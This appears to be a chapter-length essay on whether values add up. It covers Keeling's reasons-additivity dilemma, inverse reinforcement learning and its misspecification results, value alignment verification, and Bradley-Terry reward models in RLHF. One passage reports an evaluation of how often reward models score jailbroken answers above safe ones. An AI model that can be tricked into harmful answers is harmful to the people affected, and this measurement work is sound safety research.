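Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* argues that adding up reasons gives the wrong verdicts even in two simple cases. In one, you need baked beans and a purple scarf, and you should go into a shop if it sells either. In the other, you want a plant that needs little water and flowers in summer, and you should buy one only if it does both. In Keeling's version of the additive model, a factor adds its weight when present and subtracts it when absent, and you should act if the total is above zero.

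With weights v and w, the total is v − w when only the first factor is present and w − v when only the second is. These are negatives of each other, so they can't both be above zero, as the shop requires. The plant requires neither to be above zero, which is possible only if both equal zero. If a total of exactly zero were enough, the model could represent the shop but not the plant. Counting absent factors as zero has the same result.

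An obvious fix is to add a constant to the total. Keeling replies that the shop and the plant would need different constants, and that a constant acts as an extra reason that doesn't seem to feature in our deliberation. This is less of a problem for utility weights, which people use to compare options. Suppose each item or feature is worth 1, going into the shop takes effort worth 0.5, and the plant's price is worth 1.5. Then either item alone justifies going in, but the plant is worth buying only if it has both features. The constants represent the effort and the price, which people do think about. Keeling stipulates that such background considerations cancel out, but in most real choices they don't.

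Keeling considers another case less damaging, but it is worse for anyone fitting weights. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they are a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat more bearable. If he should run when it is both hot and rainy or neither, but not when it is only hot or only rainy, no combination of weights and a constant gives the right answer in all four cases. A defender of additivity can reply that the factor that really matters is how uncomfortable the run would be, and Keeling grants that this kind of reply is not obviously ad hoc.

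### Whether the new weights transfer

Replacing heat and rain with discomfort makes the runner's utility additive, but the analyst still has to work out how uncomfortable each kind of weather is. The interaction between heat and rain is now in the definition of discomfort instead of the utility function. This is progress if the new feature also applies elsewhere. Discomfort should help to predict whether he runs in snow or wind, whereas a weight on "not both hot and rainy" would not help with snow. Similarly, moral desert should help to predict what someone who shares Kant's view thinks about prizes, pardons and prison sentences.

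The Moral Machine models provide a rough test. The feature for humans against animals corrected the model's prediction in the case of the pregnant woman and the cat, and it sounds like a plausible ultimate value. But after Agrawal and colleagues added it, the model made new errors in dilemmas that set criminals against animals, because people did not extend the same protection to criminals, and they had to add a separate feature for those dilemmas. Someone who had learned the first feature from a survey without criminals would have had no evidence that it would fail in such dilemmas.

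Their final model predicts new answers as well as the network does, but those answers come from the same website, with the same 20 characters and the same kind of accident. Kim and colleagues suggested the harder test of learning weights on abstract features in one kind of dilemma and using them to predict choices in another. For example, weights on youth or lawbreaking learned from choices about car accidents could predict who people would choose to receive a kidney. If the ultimate values are the same in both, the weights should carry over without new features for each kind of case.

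## Rewards inferred from demonstrated behaviour

Nobody can write a survey question for every situation a robot will meet. Inverse reinforcement learning works from behaviour instead. A computer observes a demonstrator, such as a driver, making many decisions in a row, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can.

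Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. It estimated 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

Copying the behaviour directly would be simpler than inferring a reward, but the copy can fail when conditions change. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A system trained to imitate the healthy ant failed completely, but one that had learned a separate reward function used it to develop a new crawling gait.

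### Adding up features over time

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. When the driver acts, transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. Each state has a reward, and a discount factor just below 1 makes later rewards count slightly less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Since the results are uncertain, a policy is a lottery over whole histories, and its value is the expected sum of the discounted rewards. Like the QALY, this sum assumes that utility is additive over time.

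Researchers often also assume that the reward is linear in features, with a list of weights w. The value of a policy is then:

value = w · μ

Here μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Because the weights are fixed, they can be taken outside both the sum over time and the average over possible histories, so these totals determine the policy's value once the weights are given.

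Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same value under any weights. Abbeel and Ng used this in 2004 to show that a robot can do as well as the demonstrator by her own standards, without anyone knowing those standards, if it matches her totals. If each total is off by at most δ, the robot's value is off by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. But the guarantee covers only the features on the list. If the driver also cares about her passengers' comfort and the list omits it, a robot could match all her totals and still make the passengers carsick.

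### Three ways to pass a lorry

Suppose a driver often gets stuck behind a slow lorry on a two-lane road. She has three policies, with these expected totals per trip:

| Policy | Minutes saved | Times over the centre line | Collisions per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overtake when the road is clear | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Overtake at the first gap | 6 | 2 | 10 |

Over many trips, she stays behind 20% of the time, waits for a clear road 70% of the time, and takes the first gap 10% of the time. On average, she saves 3.4 minutes and crosses the line 0.9 times per trip, with an expected 2.6 collisions per 100,000 trips.

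Many mixtures of policies could have the same totals in a richer example. The maximum-entropy method chooses the most random one, because it assumes the least beyond what the totals require. The result is the logit rule, and the weights are the ones that maximum likelihood would give. To find them, the computer starts with any weights and repeatedly adjusts each one in proportion to a simple difference:

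gradient = observed feature total − total expected under the current weights

With all weights at zero, the three policies are equally likely, and the expected totals are 3.33 minutes saved, 1 crossing and 4.33 collisions. The demonstrated totals differ from these by +0.07, −0.10 and −1.73, so the weight on time rises and the other two fall, the weight on collisions most. After each weight changes by a tenth of its difference, the expected time saved is only 2.3 minutes, so the next step raises the weight on time much more. The adjustments stop when all three expected totals match the demonstrated ones.

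On a real trip the driver makes hundreds of smaller choices. For each set of weights, the computer works backwards from the end of the trip to calculate how good each state is, given what could happen afterwards. It then works forwards to calculate how often a driver with these weights would reach each state, which gives the expected totals.

The first version of this method, from 2008, had a problem when transitions were uncertain. It maximised the randomness of whole histories, including randomness due to luck, which Rawat and Rust note makes the model risk-seeking. A 2010 version, called maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the person's choices.

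### Different rewards for the same behaviour

The lorry data do not determine the driver's weights. Her three percentages provide two independent log-odds, but there are three weights to find. Both of these sets fit her choices exactly, apart from rounding:

| | Minute saved | Crossing the centre line | One more collision per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.40 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Second set | 0.63 | −1.00 | −0.28 |

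Avoiding one collision is worth about 86,000 minutes, or 60 days, under the first set of weights. It is worth about 30 days under the second, where some of her reluctance to overtake comes from a dislike of crossing the line. On a road with a passing lane, she could overtake without crossing the centre line, saving six minutes but adding ten collisions per 100,000 trips. A robot with the first set of weights would refuse to overtake there, and a robot with the second would probably do it. Watching her on the new road would settle which robot is right, which no amount of watching her behind lorries on the old road could do.

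Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, face a similar difficulty with larger features. They first learn what each of several human values means in a given setting, then represent each person's priorities as weights on those values. In one of their two simulated tests, which uses route choices in a road network inspired by Shanghai's, correlations between the values make the weights harder to learn.

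Sequences of actions add another ambiguity. Suppose we give the driver 10 points for entering a village and take them away when she leaves, with a small adjustment for discounting. Her total for the trip changes by the same amount whatever she does, so her behaviour stays the same. For any function h of the state and discount factor γ, these two rewards explain behaviour equally well:

r(s, a) and r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

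The expectation in the second reward uses the old transition probabilities. If "take the bridge road" used to lead to the village, the reward for that action may include the village's 10 points. After the bridge closes, a robot with this reward could still take the bridge road to collect those points.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The model then reproduces her behaviour perfectly, but this reward is generally not her own and may predict her behaviour badly in a new environment. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can identify her rewards up to a constant.

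### A driving test for values

A robot can behave well in one environment without having exactly the right weights. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) work out how to test whether a robot is aligned with a person by asking it a small number of questions. They count the robot as aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. They assume that the robot always acts optimally under its own weights and uses the same features as the person.

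Suppose the driver's considered view is that overtaking on a clear road is the best of the three policies. Let m, l and c be the robot's weights on minutes, crossings and collisions. Subtracting the totals of the worse policies from those of the best one gives two conditions:

- 4m + l + c > 0, so it prefers overtaking on a clear road to staying behind.
- −2m − l − 8c > 0, so it prefers overtaking on a clear road to taking the first gap.

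Any robot that passes both will choose the right policy. Each condition restricts the weights to one side of a plane, and the acceptable weights are those on the correct side of every plane. The inequalities have to be strict because a robot with all its weights at zero would rate every policy equally and could choose the right one only by chance.

The tester does not need to see the weights, because asking which of two trajectories the robot prefers checks one inequality. In one small grid world, the person's reward was 50 for a green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue water square, and two such questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in particular states, exact verification is impossible.

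Brown and colleagues built a test from preferences between trajectories in a driving simulation, without assuming that the person could state her weights. With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions originally collected. A test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate, which is much less reassuring for a safety test, though this was only a small pilot study.

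Both sets of weights in the lorry example pass the two-question test but imply different preferences about the passing lane, so a test built for one environment need not guarantee good behaviour in another. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially constructed environments would be enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. But the tester would have to know the reward function, be able to build any environment, and see the robot's entire policy in both. A more practical concern is that the robot and the person may not share the same features. A robot that also valued something missing from the person's list could pass a test that never varied it.

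### A cautious driver who seems to like scenery

All these methods assume that the demonstrator cares about expected totals. Suppose a woman can drive to work by motorway or by a coast road. The motorway takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 70 minutes on the tenth, an average of 25 minutes. The coast road always takes 28 minutes, but she chooses it because she hates the risk of a long delay.

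An analyst who assumes that a driver maximises expected reward, and that each extra minute is equally bad for her, has to explain why she accepts three extra minutes on the coast road. The road has a view, so the analyst concludes that the view is worth at least three minutes to her. Later, a system that uses this weight chooses for her between an inland road that always takes 30 minutes and a coast road that always takes 32. It takes the coast road and wastes two minutes of her time.

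Buchak's formula can explain the original choice without assuming that she values the sea view. With r(p) = p², the motorway is worth −70 + 0.81 × 50 = −29.5, which is less than the coast road's −28. The analyst therefore can't tell from this one choice whether she dislikes risk or likes the sea. If the analyst also observed her choosing between roads whose travel times were certain, any preference for the coast in those choices would have to come from something other than risk.

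Her aversion to risk also breaks the guarantee from matching totals. A road that always takes 25 minutes has the same expected time as the motorway, but she would value it at −25 and the motorway at −29.5. If her concern is that a 70-minute trip makes her miss a meeting, a feature for arriving late would restore the guarantee, provided the state recorded how long she had been driving. If she cares about risk as such, no extra feature of individual histories will help, because her preferences are not linear in probabilities. The learner would need a model of how she treats risk. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites 2018 work by Singh and colleagues that accounts for risk sensitivity when learning rewards.

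Short-sighted people can lead a learner to a similar mistake. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a demonstrator in a grid world who looks at most four steps ahead. She heads for a nearby reward at the bottom because she cannot see a better one at the top. A learner that assumes she can see both concludes that the bottom reward is not much worse than the top one. In their simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than the person's irrationality did. When the learner knew about the irrationality, it sometimes made the person's rewards easier to infer.

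### How much a wrong model matters

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it is useful to know which mistakes are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, build on their earlier proof that a learner using the logit rule with the wrong sensitivity multiplies the rewards by the wrong constant but still ranks every policy correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the matching result for the maximum causal entropy model, where a wrong weight on entropy is the only harmless mistake.

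This tolerance holds only if the sensitivity is wrong by the same factor in every state. A driver who makes more errors on icy roads would violate this condition. Ranking every policy correctly is also a demanding requirement. If the learner only has to identify the best policy, the logit rule works for any demonstrator who takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes.

Skalse and Abate measure error with a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are typically about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the learner has even slightly the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, no distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed without restricting which rewards the person might have. The result applies to the logit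 rule, the maximum causal entropy model and the assumption that people behave optimally.

Such a small mistake can matter a great deal when the stakes are large. Suppose a manoeuvre fails 1% of the time, and the demonstrator gains K points if it works and loses 99K if it fails. Its expected value is zero, so she is indifferent to it. A learner that puts the chance of failure at 1.1% can explain her indifference with a gain of K and a loss of about 90K. If it is later given the true odds, it will value the manoeuvre at 0.99K − 0.90K, or about 0.09K. With K at 1,000, that is roughly 90 points. If everything else she cares about is worth a point or two, the learner will give up all of it to perform a manoeuvre to which she is indifferent.

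Any mistake about the odds, however small, can cause an arbitrarily large error if K is large enough. A wrong discount factor can do the same, because the village points from earlier cancel at only one discount factor and the number of points can be arbitrarily large.

Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. Someone who prefers A to B by only 0.01 on the logit scale chooses A 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if she prefers B by the same amount. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the ranking inferred from her choices. Skalse and Abate do not find this case very worrying, since someone who is nearly indifferent loses little if her ranking is reversed.

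Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they start with a negative result of their own. When actions are continuous, someone could construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose data lead to a very large error in the weights. The construction changes her behaviour at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under two further assumptions, they prove a bound:

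expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average difference between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the weights change. The two assumptions are that a single set of weights fits best and that c is greater than zero.

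The lorry example violates both. Moving from the first set of weights to the second doesn't change any choice probability, so c is zero and there is no bound. With only two weights, or with data from both roads, the fit could have a single best answer. Even then, c can be so small that the bound permits a large error.

Hong and colleagues also prove that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because the limit on D also grows with the largest possible reward, which corresponds to K in the manoeuvre example. If K is bounded and the weights are uniquely determined, a small enough mistake causes only a small error. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including those in which enormous gains and losses almost cancel. The two papers also measure error differently. Weights of 0.01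 and −0.01 are very close by Hong and colleagues' measure, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

The numerical bound can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows D to be as high as 8. A model that assigns equal probability to all four actions has a D of at most 1.39.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In grid worlds with simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or underestimated how often they would slip off course, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of the demonstrator. Hong and colleagues then asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Estimates of where they were trying to land improved steadily as the assumed model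 moved from near-perfect piloting towards how they actually flew.

However, each of these experiments inferred only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate's large errors arise because different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and a single unknown left little room for that. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. One such restriction is a short list of features with limited weights, which helps only if those features and weights can express the person's true reward.

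### Beliefs or preferences

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s as dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that its standard model has the same logit formula as maximum causal entropy. Economists assume that the person always chooses what is best for her, and that her choices look random because the analyst cannot see some of her reasons. In the machine learning version, she has a direct preference for varying her behaviour.

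What a robot should do depends on why the driver took the first gap on 10% of her trips. If these were lapses, a robot that always waited for a clear road would improve on her driving, but if she did it only when she was rushing someone to hospital, the same robot would be too slow in those emergencies.

Economists have also closely studied how to tell beliefs from preferences, which was the difficulty with the coloured beads in Bihar. By Rawat and Rust's count, a problem with ten states and two actions has 211 unknowns, most of them beliefs about which states the actions lead to. The analyst can observe only ten choice probabilities from behaviour, and has to get the rest from somewhere else.

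The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from data. The analyst also needs a reference point, such as a known reward for one action in each state. Lee and colleagues, for example, set a reader's reward for giving up on a serialised story to zero. If the reference point is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. Some predictions are unaffected, because they are the same under every reward function that fits the data.

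When the rewards are known, the analyst can infer beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving, and inferred from the direction of their serves how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed. They attributed the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. If they had assumed rational expectations, the same data would have led them to infer that the players wanted something other than winning.

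Some recent methods learn rewards without estimating transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust warn that these methods still assume rational expectations, because they use the transitions that happened in place of the ones people expected.

### Missing information and changing skill

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study cases where the demonstrator acts on information missing from the records. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If nobody recorded blood pressure, a standard learner may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. A robot that therefore always gave B would mistreat every patient with low blood pressure.

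The method first fits one reward function to everyone, then holds it fixed and finds the smallest adjustments for individual patients that would make the doctors' decisions look close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the records are missing something important. In tests where the researchers knew what was missing, the adjustments grew in proportion to it. The method doesn't recover the missing facts, and it assumes that the doctors are nearly always right. If doctors often made mistakes or disagreed about what mattered, the method would also need large adjustments.

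If the analyst instead let the weights vary between patients, the doctors would seem to value treatments differently from one patient to the next. Their values would in fact be constant, and circumstance-independence would appear to fail only because of the missing column in the data.

Demonstrators may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. Suppose we know only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average shortfall from always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. A recommender can then do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better she finds thrillers than comedies, because she may end up watching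 thrillers every night whether the difference is large or small.

The recommender can learn more if she keeps choosing by the logit rule while her estimates of how much she enjoys each kind of film approach the truth. Her early experiments then matter less over time, and the recommender can use the logit rule to turn her average viewing shares into differences in reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging works when the sensitivity is known and the rewards have a fixed total. The method also requires her tastes to stay the same while she discovers them. If she starts to tire of thrillers, her old choices will mislead the recommender even if she made no mistakes.

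## Reward models trained on comparisons of chatbot answers

Developers can train a chatbot on demonstrations, which are good answers that people write for it to imitate. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore starts with comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score any answer, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

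### A weighted sum of learned features

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer z is:

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y) − r(x, z)]))

This is the logit rule with the sensitivity absorbed into the scores. If 73% of raters prefer y to z, y's score is 1 higher than z's. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, and only differences in score between answers to the same prompt affect the fit.

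The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues report that the list has 4,096 features in the language model LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. If the features were fixed, finding the weights would be a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, which is a convex problem, as described earlier. In practice, developers train the features along with the weights, so the problem is no longer guaranteed to be convex.

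The score is therefore linear in features, which is a much weaker condition than additive utility. A network can learn a feature that is high only when an answer is both accurate and polite. The network also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn separate features for accuracy about medicine and accuracy about films. Accuracy can then matter more in some conversations than in others.

Theorists usually assume more than this. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, and *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that the learner also knows how to compute them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls the linear assumption standard in RLHF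 theory and notes that an analyst can add features to capture interactions. But theorems that assume a fixed list of features do not show that the list includes enough of them.

The features can depend only on the network's input. For an ordinary reward model, that input doesn't include who the rater was, what instructions she had or what she believed about the answer, so the model is context-free with respect to all of these, however many features it has.

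### Where the size of a reward comes from

A chatbot gives each possible answer some probability, so its policy is a lottery over texts. RLHF trains it to maximise:

expected reward − τ × (distance from the original chatbot)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term treats the reward as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. But the raters never chose between lotteries, so their choices don't show how much risk of a bad text they would accept for a chance of a good one.

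Suppose a user asks for the correct dose of a medicine. The chatbot can state a dose, which may be right or wrong, or tell the user to ask a pharmacist. These two reward functions rank the three possible texts identically:

| Answer | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a pharmacist | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong dose | 0 | 0 |

If the chatbot has an 80% chance of getting the dose right, stating a dose has an expected reward of 0.8 under both functions. That is higher than the reward for referring the user to the pharmacist under the first function, but lower under the second.

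Fitting a Bradley–Terry model selects one such function based on how often raters disagree. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the right dose to a referral to a pharmacist, and 90% prefer the referral to the wrong dose. Both differences in reward are then ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, so the referral is halfway between the other two answers, and the chatbot should state a dose whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the developers then hire raters who check doses more carefully, and 99% of them prefer the referral to the wrong dose, that difference rises to 4.6 while the other stays at 2.2. The referral is now 68% of the way from the wrong dose to the right one, so the chatbot should state a dose only when it is more than 68% likely to be right. The threshold can rise in this way even if the new raters think a wrong dose is exactly as bad as the old raters did.

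A standard gamble would measure the threshold directly. Chen and Liu's method is designed for choices of that kind, which ordinary RLHF data lack.

The size of the rewards also matters when improving a chatbot's answers to one prompt makes its answers to another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting a spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two corrections as about equally important. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best chatbot if it learns only which answer is better on each prompt. In their proof, two people agree about every pair of answers but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their data are identical, so any algorithm gives them the same chatbot, even though a different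 one would be better for one of them.

Noise in people's judgements can contain information about how strongly they prefer one answer, as a defender of RLHF could point out. But Whitfill and Slocum note that this noise is hard to measure because most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair. The reward model has to infer it from similar pairs. The noise can also depend on how carefully people read, as the medicine example shows.

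Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected these amounts for over 25,000 pairs, which took raters roughly 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. In one test, raters chose between two chatbots that differed on only three prompts. A method trained on the amounts picked the chatbot the rater preferred, or one the rater liked equally, in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method trained on the plain comparisons. When they trained a full chatbot, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% with amounts against 51.1% with comparisons). The method trained on amounts did better when they weighted each case by the amount (56.7% against 52.8%), but it did worse on matters of style.

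This is an improvement, although nobody had to pay the amounts they stated. Using those amounts as utilities for lotteries also assumes that people value money linearly, but people choosing between money gambles often don't behave that way.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers strength of preference from response times. People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, as users of the Moral Machine did. If a rater takes 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, the method trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the answers in the first pair. It compares times only within a group, such as one rater's choices, because some people are quicker than others. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data. But response times, like error rates, also depend on how easy a difference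 is to see. A rater may spot a spelling mistake in a second and take a minute to find a wrong dose, even though the wrong dose matters more.

### When the raters disagree

The 90% in the medicine example could also mean that one rater in ten really wants something else. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grants, which slightly helps most users but greatly harms the few who need the money.

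With enough data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model provably ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers a, b, c, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Then 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and everyone prefers b to c:

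| Answer | Share preferring it to a | Share preferring it to b | Share preferring it to c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Answer b wins, although most people prefer a to b. If we remove c, the totals are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, so a wins. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives for any one set of fitted scores, but the scores depend on which other answers were in the training data.

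The reason is the matching condition from the lorry example. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and an answer with more wins needs a higher score. With all three answers, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for b, 0 for a and −1.24 for c. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters will prefer b to a, but 60% actually prefer a to b.

Whether b is the wrong winner depends on how strongly people feel. If the majority give a, b and c utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority give them 0, 1 and 0.5, the average utility is 0.94 for b and 0.6 for a. If the majority's utilities are 1, 0.1 and 0, and the minority's are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, the average is 0.92 for a and 0.46 for b. Both sets of utilities produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons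 with hidden context. The Bradley–Terry model does recover it, except with some unusual distributions, when people's departures from the average are independent between answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition fits random errors better than disagreement over Pell Grants.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the majority falsely rank the answers a, c, b, the totals become 1.2 for a, 0.8 for b and 1.0 for c, so their favourite, a, wins.

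*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that people with strong preferences tend to lose influence. In its example, 70% of people gain a utility of 1 from an option and the rest lose M. If M is 10, the average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. But under the logit rule, a person who gains 1 chooses the option 73% of the time and a person who loses 10 almost never does, so the option gets 0.7 × 73%, or 51%, of choices and a positive score. Raising M to 1,000 would hardly change this result. The paper also shows that, for linear utilities and normally distributed features, the fit weights each person by how unpredictable their choices are.

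Their sign estimator instead picks the scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of the size of the gaps. On simulated people modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. They are not in the example with the 70% and the 30%, and the sign estimator would also choose the harmful option there, because that option gets 51% of the choices.

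Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO doesn't solve the problem, because it still assumes the Bradley–Terry model and has no theory of whose preferences should count.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model give each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number. An answer that everyone considers mediocre could have the same average score as one that half of raters love and half hate, but the second answer's scores would be much more spread out.

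They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without the reward model knowing which instruction applied. Such a mixture can make a chatbot easier to "jailbreak", meaning to trick into giving a harmful answer, because harmful answers are often helpful to the person asking. They counted how often each model gave a jailbroken answer a higher score than a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness:

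| Training data | Score used | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Pessimistic end of distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by a score near the bottom of their distribution, which penalises answers that do well under one instruction and badly under the other. Learning a distribution did not help by itself. The designers deliberately gave up linearity in probabilities by ranking this way, and the caution is their choice rather than the raters'. The ranking could also be far too cautious. The cut-off was the lowest 1% of the distribution, so if 2% of raters strongly disliked an answer and everyone else loved it, the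 2% would decide its score.

### Weights for each rater

If the dataset records who made each choice, the simplest way for the reward model to use that information is to give each rater her own sensitivity, which separates careful raters from careless ones. This method still assumes that all raters rank answers the same way, so it cannot represent two careful people with opposite tastes. Liu and colleagues describe a more flexible kind of model, which uses a matrix to turn facts about the rater into weights on the answer's features. It resembles the linear context logit, with the rater's characteristics in place of the menu's average features.

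In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues learn one set of features for everyone and separate weights for each person. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and learn only her weights. They tested the model on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of her other choices.

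Fitting new weights for each user on an ordinary reward model's existing features did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Training a network on everyone's pooled choices does little to teach it features on which people's tastes cancel out, and personal weights need those features. The simulated users had additive utility over the 13 properties, so the 70% doesn't show that real people's preferences have this form.

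On real people, the gains have been small. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, compared several personalised models with a plain Bradley–Terry model that ignores who is rating. Their own model, VRF, also estimates how uncertain it is about each user's weights. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly, averaged over users it had trained on and new ones:

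| Model | PersonalLLM (simulated users, very diverse) | TL;DR (summaries) | PRISM (real users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

The plain model beat all three older personalised models even on the simulated users, whose preferences were designed to differ. A fourth personalised model, PReF, did much worse on simulated users it had not trained on, predicting 81.1% of their choices compared with 94.4% for those it had. The users in PRISM, who come from many countries, averaged only 5.7 conversations each, which is very little data for learning a person's weights. VRF improved on the plain model by only 1.7 percentage points on PRISM.

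A larger network may help as much. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled model with 7 billion parameters predicted 64% of the choices of new PRISM users, about three percentage points more than a similar model with 0.5 billion. Lee and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the two studies divided the data differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

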